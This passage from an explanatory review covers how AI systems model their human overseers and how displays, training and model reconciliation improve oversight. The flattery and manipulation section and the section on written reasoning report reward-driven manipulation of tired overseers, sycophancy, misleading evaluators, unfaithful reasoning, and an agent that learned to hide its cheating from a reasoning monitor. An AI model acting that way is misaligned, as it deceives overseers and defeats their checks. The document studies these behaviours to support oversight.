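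Such a model may have to cover a person's goals, beliefs, attention and limits. The correspondence agent mostly needs the research leader's goals. The car needs to represent where the driver is looking, how fast she can react and who she thinks is steering. Designers have four main ways to build the model:

- They can write it by hand, using psychology and experiments. For example, they might specify that a driver who has looked away for longer needs more warning. Engineers can inspect such a model, but it covers only what its designers thought of.
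- The system can infer beliefs and goals from what the person does.
- The system can ask. This is direct, but it takes up the person's attention, and people don't always know the answer, as the pilots who were unaware of gaps in their knowledge showed.
- Developers can train a model on records of human behavior. It may pick up patterns that nobody wrote down, but it is harder to inspect and may fail for people unlike those in the records.

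Many systems combine these approaches. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest building tested theories of human behavior into a system's planning, or adding explicit rules to a learned model. They also mention a mix of inferring and asking, in which the system takes a small action and checks the person's reaction before committing.

### Inferring what a driver believes

Suppose a car has just handed the steering back to its driver, and a sensor then detects that her hands are off the wheel. The car can use Bayes' rule to estimate whether she knows she is in control, combining how likely she was to hold each belief before the sensor reading with how well that belief explains the reading. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

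| | She knows she is in control | She thinks the car is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the observation | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of hands off the wheel, given this belief | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| The two multiplied | 0.045 | 0.07 |
| Probability after the observation | 0.045 ÷ 0.115 = 0.39 | 0.07 ÷ 0.115 = 0.61 |

The dangerous belief was unlikely at first, but it is now the more likely one, because a driver who holds it is 14 times as likely to have their hands off the wheel as one who doesn't.

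The car should not treat 0.61 as a fact, since the driver may just be scratching her nose. But an unnecessary warning does little harm, while a car that nobody is steering may crash. So the car should take back the steering at once, tell her it has done so, and hand over again only after she responds in a way that shows she has understood. If she does not, it should slow down and stop somewhere safe.

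The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If drivers who know they are in control take their hands off the wheel with probability 0.2 rather than 0.05, the result falls from 0.61 to 0.28. Getting the same sensor reading a second later adds little evidence, because hands that are off the wheel will usually still be off it then, whatever the driver believes. If the car counts the second reading as independent evidence, it will wrongly raise the probability to 0.96.

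### Inferring misunderstandings in a team

Seo, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, applied the same reasoning to several people at once. Their program considers each belief that a team member might hold and calculates:

probability of the belief ∝ (probability beforehand) × (probability of each action the person took, given the situation and that belief)

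If the most likely beliefs of two team members differ, the program reports a misunderstanding.

One of their simulated tasks concerns protamine, a drug that restores blood clotting near the end of heart surgery. The team should give it over 5–10 minutes, because a single large dose can cause a life-threatening reaction. A trainee anesthesiologist may wrongly expect to give it all at once, as with heparin, the drug it counteracts. The surgeon cannot see the mistake because a sterile drape separates the surgeon from the trainee.

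The researchers generated 300 simulated operations, and the trainee had the wrong idea in 155 of them. When the surgeon asked for the drug, before any harm occurred, the program detected the problem in 119 of the 155 (76.8%). Its overall accuracy was 66.3%, which implies about 65 false alarms in the 145 operations where the team agreed. Seo and colleagues consider false alarms less critical when lives are at stake, but surgeons might well start ignoring the program if about a third of its alerts are wrong.

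In the second task, a nurse had to fetch either sutures or a scalpel, and the program could not tell which one a colleague had requested. It detected 75.9% of misunderstandings from the first few steps and 98.5% from the whole sequence.

Both tests were easier than real surgery because the researchers generated the data with the same rules of behavior they had given the program. In the protamine task, for example, they assumed that trainees who understood the procedure would communicate more.

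A later system learned those rules from real people. In *Socratic*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) had 40 participants work with a simulated robot on two computer tasks, carrying boxes and rescuing flood victims. Participants clicked on where they meant to go next, and the system used 30% of these clicks, along with the participants' movements, to learn how intentions lead to actions. It could then infer a new person's intention from movements alone. The system interrupted when it estimated that a better-coordinated plan would help the team more than the interruption would hurt it.

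In a randomized trial with 60 new participants, coached teams scored 90.8 on the box task, compared with 78.6 for uncoached teams, and rescued 6.1 of 7 victims, compared with 5.3. The coach spoke up about four times per round in the first task and twice in the second. It also told people what to do, while the other group got no advice, so the trial shows that the coaching helped but not how much of the benefit came from inferring people's intentions.

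### Telling goals from mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning uses behavior to infer what a person wants. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a machine learns behavior that scores well. The inverse method starts with the behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it. To do so, it has to assume something about how people turn goals into actions. A common assumption is that people usually, but not always, choose the better action:

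probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

Here β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the choices are random, and at high values the person almost always picks the best action.

In the cooperative version, the person knows the reward function and the machine does not, but both try to maximize it. The machine therefore benefits from asking or watching before it does something that may be wrong, and the person benefits from giving clear demonstrations. An agent unsure how much the research leader valued meetings with students would ask before declining five of them.

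We cannot separate a person's goals from their planning errors by observing behavior alone. In the formula, only the product of β and the value matters, so the predicted behavior stays the same if we double every value and halve β, or if we reverse the sign of both. Someone who reliably chooses the best actions by one set of values therefore looks identical to someone who reliably chooses the worst by the opposite set. We dismiss the second explanation only because of what we already believe about people.

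The problem also arises in ordinary cases. Suppose a driver brakes late at every junction. She may enjoy driving briskly, or she may want a smooth ride and misjudge the distance. An automated car should copy her in the first case and brake earlier in the second, but it could not tell which explanation is right by watching her brake late at another thousand junctions.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is probably not enough to infer people's preferences, because human planning departs systematically from the rationality the method assumes. They add that it could still help keep representations aligned. The car therefore needs evidence other than the driver's braking. It could ask her which ride she prefers, or its designers could use research on how people misjudge distance. Her answer might also be mistaken, but probably not in the same way as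 her braking.

### Theory of mind in language models

Language models already represent a good deal about people before anyone gives them a model of an overseer. Anthropic explains on its Alignment Science Blog that a system trained to predict text has to model the beliefs, intentions and desires of the people in the text, much as a novelist does with characters.

Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states to others theory of mind. In the classic false-belief test, children hear a story in which Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and his mother moves it while he is out. They are then asked where Maxi will look for it. To answer correctly, they have to separate what Maxi believes from what is true.

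*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the early results. Kosinski had 40 new stories written to rule out memorization, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Another comparison found GPT-4 at human level on false beliefs and above it on irony. But Ullman showed that small changes to a story could make GPT-3.5 fail. In one story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". The model correctly predicted that the label would mislead them, but it often made the same prediction when a change removed the false belief, such as making the bag transparent.

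Those models are several generations old, and passing the classic tests means little now. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the stories and their answers are all over the internet and probably in most training data. Researchers have therefore designed new tests, and some have looked inside the models to see how they reach their answers.

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) mainly studied how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, solves the task. They found one group of components that tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and another that retrieves the answer. The mechanism does not seem specific to minds, because an outdated photograph, like a false belief, differs from the current state of the world. They leave open whether the model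 also does anything specific to beliefs.

A general mechanism might be good enough for overseeing AI. A driver who wrongly thinks the car is steering has an outdated record of who has control, and the system needs to notice that the record is outdated. The stories do not test whether a model tracks a real person's beliefs over hours of work and acts on them without a prompt.

### What a language model infers about its user

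Language models also infer things about the person they are talking to. Researchers look for these inferences with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to predict a trait, such as age, from the model's internal activations. They can then alter the activations and see whether the answers change. (Papers in this area call the result a "user model", meaning the machine's model of a person, the reverse of the user-models in the previous section.)

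*What Kind of User Are You?*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reports such representations in several open chatbots. In 2024, the same group had built a dashboard for one of them, Llama-2-Chat, that showed the chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status next to the conversation. Users could change an estimate, and the chatbot would then answer as if the new one were true. People who tried the dashboard liked seeing the estimates, which helped them spot biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control.

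The dashboard's probes were 94–98% accurate on role-played conversations, but Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, concludes that this neither establishes nor rules out that the chatbot had a model of the user. Garg trained a classifier on only the words and short phrases in the conversations, and it was 92–98% accurate. The role-players had written their lines to reveal the trait being probed, so a probe could succeed just by picking up their vocabulary.

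Other evidence is stronger. Changing one of the dashboard's estimates changes the answers, which word counts cannot explain, and Garg did not test these controls. In *Artificial Impressions* (2025), probes for how warm and competent a model judged a user to be did beat a classifier based on word counts.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to extract a model's inferences about its user from ordinary conversations. The researchers had a model read a conversation and answer multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user's income was low, middle or high. They then compressed the model's internal state into 128 numbers and gave only those numbers to a second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation. They adjusted the compression until the second copy gave nearly the same answers as the first.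 The 128 numbers therefore had to contain what the first copy had inferred about the user.

In Llama-3.1-8B, editing these numbers changed the model's answer about the chosen trait 78% of the time, compared with 21% for editing the full internal state. Editing the numbers also changed answers about other traits 37% of the time, so a user who corrected their income on a dashboard might unknowingly change the model's estimate of their education.

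Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on artificial cues, such as a sentence stating the user's gender, did almost perfectly on similar sentences but scored only about 0.4 out of 1 on real conversations. A dashboard that works in a demonstration may therefore fail with ordinary users. The three models represented the average user as male, European and middle-income, though without much confidence, and the choice of conversations probably influenced this result.

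These were small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread studied larger models by training a system to translate activations into plain text. In tests on models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed traits such as the user's gender. But the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so an overseer should not assume they are faithful.

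Frontier models also respond to who their overseer is. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models 280 different user identities through Claude Code, a programming tool that can show the model the user's email address. When the identity was a well-known AI figure's, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said. For Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, the drop was 5 points, and Claude was also less suspicious of her borderline requests. Of 24 models from several companies, 22 reported lower confidence to her than to ordinary users.

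The differences are mostly small, and Zhong and colleagues saw no obvious harm in them. They still matter for oversight, because people who test AI systems may see different behavior than other users do. Reading the models' reasoning would rarely reveal this, since the latest Claude and GPT models mentioned the user's identity in less than 3% of cases.

### Flattery, manipulation and surveillance

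A car can use a model of its driver's attention to delay handing over control until the driver is ready. An AI agent could use the same kind of model to request approval when its overseer is least likely to read the request carefully. If developers reward an agent for getting its work approved, and tired overseers approve more of it, training may teach the agent to ask late in the day, even if nobody intended this.

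Flattery can arise in the same way. A language model that represents its user as wanting reassurance may agree with a bad plan, and weakening that representation reduces the flattery. This is a problem for oversight because a flattered overseer feels understood and has less reason to check the model's answers.

*You Are in Control of Your State* (2026) argues that a system that tracks a person's state can find the moments when that person is easiest to influence, and that its operator could use those moments to help the person or to keep them engaged. A more accurate model of an evaluator would also make that evaluator easier to deceive. A survey by Nguyen in *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which language models misled evaluators about the models' abilities.

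The model is also a record of the person. An employer could use data on an overseer's attention to discipline them, and an insurer might want the same data about a driver. Keeping the record secret does not fully protect the person. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's visible choices can reveal how its hidden model of the user influenced them. For example, an assistant that always books ground-floor rooms may reveal that its user has trouble with stairs.

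The safest protection is to store less data about the driver. A detail matters only if it would change what someone should do, so the car needs to detect whether the driver is ready now but doesn't need last month's record of where she looked.

### Validating the model and deciding who may see it

A model of the human can fail in two ways. The display may not match what the system has inferred, or the inference itself may be false. Holmov and colleagues tested only for the first, since they compared their results with the model's own answers and not with facts about the users.

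To test for the second, developers have to compare the system's estimates with real people. For the car, they could stop a simulator at random moments and ask drivers who is steering. When the car puts the probability of a mistaken belief near 0.61, drivers should be mistaken about 61% of the time. Developers should check this separately for different groups. For example, a driver with arthritis may rest her hands on the wheel so lightly that the sensor misses them, and the car would keep inferring that she is confused.

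People have a strong claim to see what a system has inferred about them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) cites an argument that showing people these inferences is ethically necessary, because they may include protected traits such as gender or religion. *You Are in Control of Your State* adds that people should be able to learn what evidence the system uses and what its goals are. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes Latent Mirror, an interface that could let people question and change the system's model of them.

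Letting people change everything in the system's model of them would be a mistake. A driver could silence an alarm by marking herself as attentive. Holmov and colleagues found that language models refuse the same harmful requests less often when someone edits the models' estimate of the user's intentions so that those intentions look benign. A reasonable approach is to let people see the whole model and correct their goals and personal details, but to change safety estimates only in response to evidence, such as the driver looking back at the road.

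Outside auditors need access too, because an overseer cannot easily tell whether an AI system is using its model of them to steer their decisions. Most of the methods described here require the system's internal activations, which only the developer can provide if the system is closed. Employers need much less access, because they have to know that the monitoring works but not how often each overseer looked away.

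## Transparency, displays and training that improve the overseer's model

A car that models its driver well may detect that she wrongly thinks the car is steering, but it still has to correct her mistake. Designers can improve an overseer's model of a system through what it displays, what people learn before using it, and how predictably it behaves. More information does not always help, and some of it makes the system's wrong advice more convincing.

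### State, reasons and outcome

Researchers call a system transparent if it gives people the information they need to understand and predict it. Many of them organize that information with a model that Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and her colleagues proposed in 2014. It starts from situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next. The model has a level of information to support each part:

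- Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and plans. A car might display "slowing down behind the truck".
- Level 2 covers its reasons and constraints, such as "the left lane is closed".
- Level 3 covers predicted outcomes and their uncertainty, such as "you will probably have to steer through the roadworks in two minutes".

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews experiments that tested these levels with simulated military robots. In one, by Selkowitz and colleagues, people watched for threats while monitoring a robot that carried a squad's supplies. When the display showed the robot's predictions as well as its state and main reason for acting, people understood and predicted its actions better, and their workload did not increase. Adding the robot's uncertainty brought no further benefit. *Agent Transparency for an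 Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), an earlier study of the same robot, found no significant difference in situation awareness between levels.

Mercado and colleagues had students review an agent's plans for a group of unmanned vehicles. The students were best at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones when they saw all three levels, and they took no longer to decide. Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with uncertainty as a separate item. People again did best with the most information, but they were slower.

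Reviewers disagree about the overall effect of transparency. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues that found a large benefit for accuracy. But Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. An average over such different displays is of limited use to designers, who need to know which information helps with which mistake.

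The right amount of transparency also depends on the person. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) still uses the three levels, but points out that people who know a task well can often infer an agent's intent just by watching it. One way to accommodate these differences is to let people choose how much they see, but Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that this made people no more accurate than a fixed level did.

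### Reasons can make wrong advice more convincing

There is much weaker evidence that displaying reasons helps overseers catch errors, which is mainly what they are there to do. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions. An automated aid recommended one of them and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display also showed how the aid had scored each vehicle. A careful reader could spot the aid's mistakes from this display, because the graph left out any factor the aid had missed.

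With the extra information, students accepted more of the correct advice, decided faster and reported a lower workload. But they did not reject more of the wrong advice.

A common way of scoring such decisions can hide this problem. Psychologists use a measure called d′ for how well people tell right advice from wrong:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose overseers accept 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 1.09. If a new display raises the 80% to 88% and leaves the 40% unchanged, d′ rises to 1.43 even though the overseers catch no more errors than before. Tests of oversight displays should therefore report the rejection rate for wrong advice separately.

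The recommendation itself may be part of the cause. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students a similar task, with recommendations in one half and none in the other. Recommendations made the students' choices faster and more accurate, but made them worse at noticing errors in the system's supporting information. That information significantly improved choices only when a recommendation came with it. So a designer may have to choose between good immediate decisions and close scrutiny of the system. An employer who wants to audit a hiring system could have recruiters assess some candidates without seeing its shortlist.

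### Confidence displays

A system can also display how confident it is, so that people know when to check its advice. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, half the students saw whether the aid was "highly" confident (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60% of the time). They rejected more advice when confidence was lower. This led them to catch more wrong advice but also to reject more right advice, and overall the labels made no difference. Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from adding confidence estimates to an aid that told people how to steer a simulated ship to avoid a collision.

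An older study by McGuirl and Sarter was more encouraging. Pilots who saw an aid's changing confidence while dealing with ice on the aircraft were less likely to follow its wrong advice. But the aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting it. When advice is right 60% of the time and there are only two options, people who reject it without checking will be wrong 60% of the time. A confidence display helps most when low-confidence advice is usually wrong, or when people have the time and information to check it.

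### Displays of behavior and constraints

Pilots reading a mode label have to remember what that mode does, and there can be too much to remember. According to Aviation Today's *reducing mode errors through design* (2005), a NASA study found 289 rules for changes between vertical modes in the MD-11 airliner, and the training material documented fewer than half of them. Labels that looked alike could stand for very different flight paths.

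In *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, Mumaw proposes an "interpreter" display that shows in simple graphics what the automation is doing and what it will do next. In the MD-88 incident that Rushby analyzed, such a display could have shown the climb continuing past 5,000 feet, whereas the actual display showed only a blank.

The interpreter is an extra display that airlines could add to existing cockpits. Mumaw attributes the lack of better displays to economics, since manufacturers want pilots to be able to move between versions of an aircraft without a new license, and a redesign adds certification risk and training costs. The interpreter fits the research on modes well, but it has had only an initial evaluation.

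Ecological interface design displays the constraints that any solution must respect, rather than the automation's reasoning, so that people can judge a solution for themselves. Vicente and Rasmussen introduced it in 1992 for industrial control rooms. Designers first describe the work at five levels, from its purpose, through the physical laws and processes involved, down to individual components and their locations. The level above explains why something is there, and the level below explains how it works. The display then shows these links between levels.

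One design for air traffic control draws a circle around an aircraft to represent its possible headings and speeds. Each nearby aircraft adds a triangle that covers the combinations of heading and speed that would lead to a conflict. If the computer recommends a heading and speed inside a triangle, the controller can see that the advice is unsafe without knowing how the computer arrived at it.

If another aircraft reports the wrong position, its triangle appears in the wrong place on the display and may leave a gap that looks safe but isn't. The controller can detect the error by comparing the triangle with the aircraft's radar position, which comes from a separate source. But with a position error of 7.5 nautical miles, the mismatch is too small to see once the aircraft are more than 50 miles apart. Designers can make the comparison easier by highlighting the matching aircraft when the controller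 clicks on a triangle.

In 2000, Burns tested displays of this kind for a power plant. People detected sensor faults fastest with a display that kept related data apart, but their diagnosis was fastest and most accurate with the display that integrated the data most closely.

*Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) recommended ecological displays for AI assistants, such as those that complete a programmer's code, but did not test them. AI agents have since begun to work unattended for much longer. An ecological display for such an agent might show which files and accounts the agent can change, which changes can be undone, and where its next action falls relative to those limits.

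### Training before use

People can also learn about a system before they work with it. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this. Sixty people, each flying a simulated aircraft, worked with an AI-controlled aircraft to identify targets and their weapons. One group first read a six-page model card, a document describing how the AI chose its targets and what it was good and bad at. Another group had a practice round with the AI, and a control group learned only how to give it commands.

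Both trained groups learned sooner to leave the dangerous work to the AI aircraft, which took less damage. Their scores were no higher, though:

| | Model card | Practice round | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per round | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
| Questions answered correctly, out of 3 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and three questions are too few to measure anyone's mental model well.

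People learned different things from the two kinds of training. Those who read the card could better explain the system's behavior by its internal rules, but many needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read. Most participants found the card's exact formulas too complicated to use during the game. Card readers also became cautious and passed up chances for high scores. People who practiced were more willing to let the system work by itself. On the quiz, 89% of them correctly predicted its route, but only 47% knew whether it would go for a single nearby target or a distant cluster. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents with both guided and free practice.

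Even a short explanation may help if it describes a rule that people already know. In their first ship experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students that the aid took account of the rules of navigation, such as passing behind the other ship. These students followed the aid's advice more often than students in an earlier study, who followed it 71% of the time although it was right 87% of the time. But the researchers had also changed the aid to take account of those rules. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from more familiar advice rather than from the explanation.

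### Errors that people can predict

No display can make an erratic system easy to predict. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied what they called a system's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Participants decided whether to accept an AI system's judgments about whether objects were defective, and learned from feedback when to trust the system. They did better when a few features were enough to describe the boundary, and when the system failed consistently under the same conditions rather than only some of the time.

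A less accurate system can therefore be safer when a person oversees it. Suppose one car makes 50 errors in 1,000 situations, with no visible pattern. Another makes 80, all in the 100 situations with heavy rain. A driver can learn to take over from the second car whenever it rains hard. If she makes a mistake in 10 of those 100 situations, she and the car make 10 errors in total. With the first car, she can't tell when to take over, so she may fail to prevent most of the 50 errors.

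The systems in that experiment were artificial, so its result is weak evidence about how predictable today's models are. Later work suggests that language models are hard to predict. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people who see a model answer one question guess which others it can answer. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one, because people trust it on the wrong questions. Newer models fail less often, but this also gives overseers fewer chances to learn which questions a model gets wrong. A monitor based on action records, like the one Cho and colleagues built, could warn the overseer even if no person could describe the pattern of errors.

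Overseers can also learn a boundary more easily if they see the conditions that cause the errors. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) had people decide whether to land a probe on Mars with advice from a simulated AI system. In one version, with 90 participants, the system was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather. Some people first saw the weather, the satellite positions and the angle of entry, while others saw only charts of the proposed landing. Those who saw the conditions were significantly less likely to end up agreeing with the system when it was wrong, though they still agreed with it in roughly 40% of those cases.

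### When information gets in the way

Seeing how a model works can distract people from its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some people saw the weight the model gave to each feature, such as the number of bathrooms. When the model used only two features, these people became good at predicting its estimates. But people who saw the weights were worse at noticing when the model badly mispriced an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected information overload, and found that pointing out the unusual features helped people correct the mistake.

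A single extra detail can do similar harm. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, described in the 2018 review, an agent called RoboLeader suggested new routes for a convoy. When it added a reason, such as "dense fog ahead", people followed it less blindly and chose better routes. When it also stated how old the report was ("1 hour"), the benefit disappeared. People may not have known how to interpret an hour-old fog report. The designers could have had the agent work out what the report's age implied and say that the fog had probably cleared.

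Designers can avoid some of this by leaving out what the overseer already knows. Model reconciliation, for example, explains a plan by correcting only the parts of a person's model that make the plan look wrong.

### Making people think first

Designers can make information harder to skip if people don't examine it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this, called "cognitive forcing functions", with 199 people who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. People had to decide before they saw the AI system's suggestion, wait for it, or click to ask for it. With all three, people relied less on wrong suggestions than those who received the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

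This took effort, and people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking. Overseers who dislike it may need the help more, and would probably be the first to try to bypass the forced pause.

Srivastava and colleagues tried another version, in which people had to mark each of six charts as good, bad or "maybe". This tended to make the task more demanding and frustrating, and it did not significantly improve performance. Everyone in their study also had to judge the landing before seeing the AI system's advice. People who had not seen the weather still followed wrong advice more often, so making overseers think first is not enough if they lack the facts they need. A forced pause also doesn't help a driver who has two seconds to react. It suits slower decisions that are hard to reverse, such as rejecting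 a job candidate or letting an AI agent delete a database.

### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, and often their plans, before they answer or act. The reasoning, which seems to be ideal Level 2 information, helps an overseer only if it is faithful, meaning that it mentions what actually determined the answer.

Researchers often test this by slipping a hint into a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, it must have influenced the answer, so faithful reasoning should mention it:

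faithfulness = (answers that follow the hint and acknowledge it) ÷ (all answers that changed to follow the hint)

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models not trained to reason at length could give plausible reasons for answers that a hidden bias had produced. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), from Anthropic, tested two models that were trained to reason at length. When a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation may still be unfaithful.

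Other studies from 2025 show why a model's written reasoning is still worth reading. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to look for cheating by an AI agent on programming tasks. The second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind attribute the apparent conflict to task difficulty. A model can follow a simple hint without writing about it, but if using the hint takes several steps, it usually has to write them down. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that most leading models could be monitored fairly easily, though imperfectly, through their reasoning.

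Developers can easily make this source of information unreliable. When Baker and colleagues penalized an agent during training for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

Newer models still leave small influences out of their reasoning, such as the user's identity in the study by Zhong and colleagues. An overseer should therefore take a worrying plan in the reasoning seriously, but should not treat harmless-looking reasoning as proof that nothing is wrong. The agent that declines students' meetings might truthfully write "this slot is taken" every time. The research leader would learn more by submitting the same request under a professor's name and seeing whether the agent finds a slot.

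### Choosing a feature

The table matches each of four kinds of mistake to the feature with the best evidence. The evidence is uneven, and the case for the first feature rests more on analysis of past incidents than on experiments.

| What the overseer gets wrong | Example | Feature with the best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's state | A pilot thinks the aircraft will level off, but it has left the mode that would do so | A display of actual behavior, like the one Mumaw proposes | Only an initial evaluation so far |
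| Its reason | A convoy leader does not know why an agent suggests a new route | A short, unambiguous reason with each suggestion, as in Wright's first experiment | It can make wrong advice more convincing |
| Its next action or the outcome | A soldier does not expect a robot to run short of supplies | Predicted outcomes, as in the studies by Selkowitz and Mercado | Reading them can take longer, and they may be wrong |
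| Its limits | A driver trusts a car in rain that it cannot handle | Consistent errors, as in Bansal's study, and a view of the conditions that cause them, as in the study by Srivastava and colleagues | Developers may be unable to make a model's errors consistent, and people still follow some wrong advice |

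## Explaining a plan by correcting the human's model

The best plan available to a robot can look like a mistake if the person supervising it has a different picture of what the robot can do or of the world around it. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of work on robots, warns that explanations based on the robot's own model may be useless to a non-expert whose model differs a lot from the robot's.

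Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) called this kind of explanation a "soliloquy" in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In their alternative, model reconciliation, the robot compares its model with the person's and explains only the differences that matter to the plan.

### Two models and one plan

The method comes from automated planning, in which a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Chakraborti and colleagues write the robot's model, M<sub>R</sub>, and the person's model of the robot, M<sub>H</sub>, as sets of facts about:

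- the initial state, such as where the robot is;
- the goal;
- the preconditions of each action, which must hold before the robot can do it;
- the effects of each action, meaning what it makes true or false;
- the cost of each action.

A program can then list every fact that appears in one model but not in the other.

Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π according to model M, and C\*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal in M. A plan that does not work in M has infinite cost there. A model reconciliation problem consists of the two models and a plan that is optimal for the robot:

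C(π, M<sub>R</sub>) = C\*(M<sub>R</sub>)

The plan needs explaining if it is not optimal in the person's model, so that C(π, M<sub>H</sub>) > C\*(M<sub>H</sub>). A complete explanation is a set of corrections, E, that makes it optimal there:

C(π, M<sub>H</sub> + E) = C\*(M<sub>H</sub> + E)

Each correction adds or removes one fact in the person's model, and the change must agree with the robot's model. The corrections are sufficient once no other plan looks better to the person than the robot's, even if their models still differ.

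### The robot that tucks in its arm

The example in the 2017 paper is Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm, which has to carry a block to another place. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move and put the block down. To the person, tucking in the arm looks like a wasted step, because the person does not know three facts:

1. Moving requires a tucked arm.
2. Moving requires a lowered torso.
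3. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

A Fetch that moved with its arm out and its torso raised could topple over.

The table covers every combination of corrections, assuming that each action costs 1. The robot's plan has four actions, so it costs 4 whenever it works.

| Facts the person learns | Cheapest plan in the person's model | Does the robot's plan look optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pick up, move, put down (3) | No, it has an unnecessary step |
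| 1 | Pick up, tuck, move, put down (4) | Yes |
| 2 | Pick up, lower torso, move, put down (4) | No, the torso would still be up |
| 3 | Pick up, move, put down (3) | No, it has an unnecessary step |
| 1 and 2 | Pick up, tuck, lower torso, move, put down (5) | No, the torso would still be up |
| 1 and 3 | Pick up, tuck, move, put down (4) | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | Pick up, tuck or lower torso, move, put down (4) | Yes, as one of two equally good plans |
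| 1, 2 and 3 | Pick up, tuck, move, put down (4) | Yes |

Telling the person that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain the plan. But if they later learn that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again, because they still don't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso. Telling them this along with either of the other two facts avoids the problem, because the plan then stays optimal whatever else they learn about the robot's model.

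The shortest explanation may also leave an overseer badly prepared to intervene. Someone who knows only fact 1 will accept the plan, but might later take manual control and drive the robot with its arm tucked and torso raised.

### Four kinds of explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues compare four kinds of explanation. The last column of the table shows how long each was in BlocksWorld, a standard test problem about stacking blocks. For this test, the researchers made the person's model by randomly deleting ten facts from the robot's model.

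| Explanation | What it contains | Does it always make the plan look optimal? | Does it survive later corrections? | Facts in the Fetch example | Facts in BlocksWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | Every difference about the actions in the plan | No | No | 3 | 4–8 |
| Model patch | Every difference | Yes | Yes | 3 | 10 |
| Minimally complete | The fewest facts that make the plan optimal | Yes | Not always | 1 | 2–3 |
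| Minimally monotonic | The fewest facts that keep it optimal after any further correction | Yes | Yes | 2 | 3–5 |

A plan patch can fail when the person's mistake concerns an action that the robot is not going to take. If the person wrongly believes that Fetch can throw the block to its destination, a list of facts about tucking and moving would not show why the robot doesn't throw it.

The choice between a minimally complete explanation and a monotonic one depends on how long the person and the robot will work together. The minimally complete explanation is enough for a single plan. The monotonic one is better for an overseer who will see many plans from the same robot, since each new explanation could otherwise make an earlier plan look like a mistake.

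### Searching for the shortest explanation

To find a minimally complete explanation, a program searches through possible versions of the person's model:

1. Start with the person's current model.
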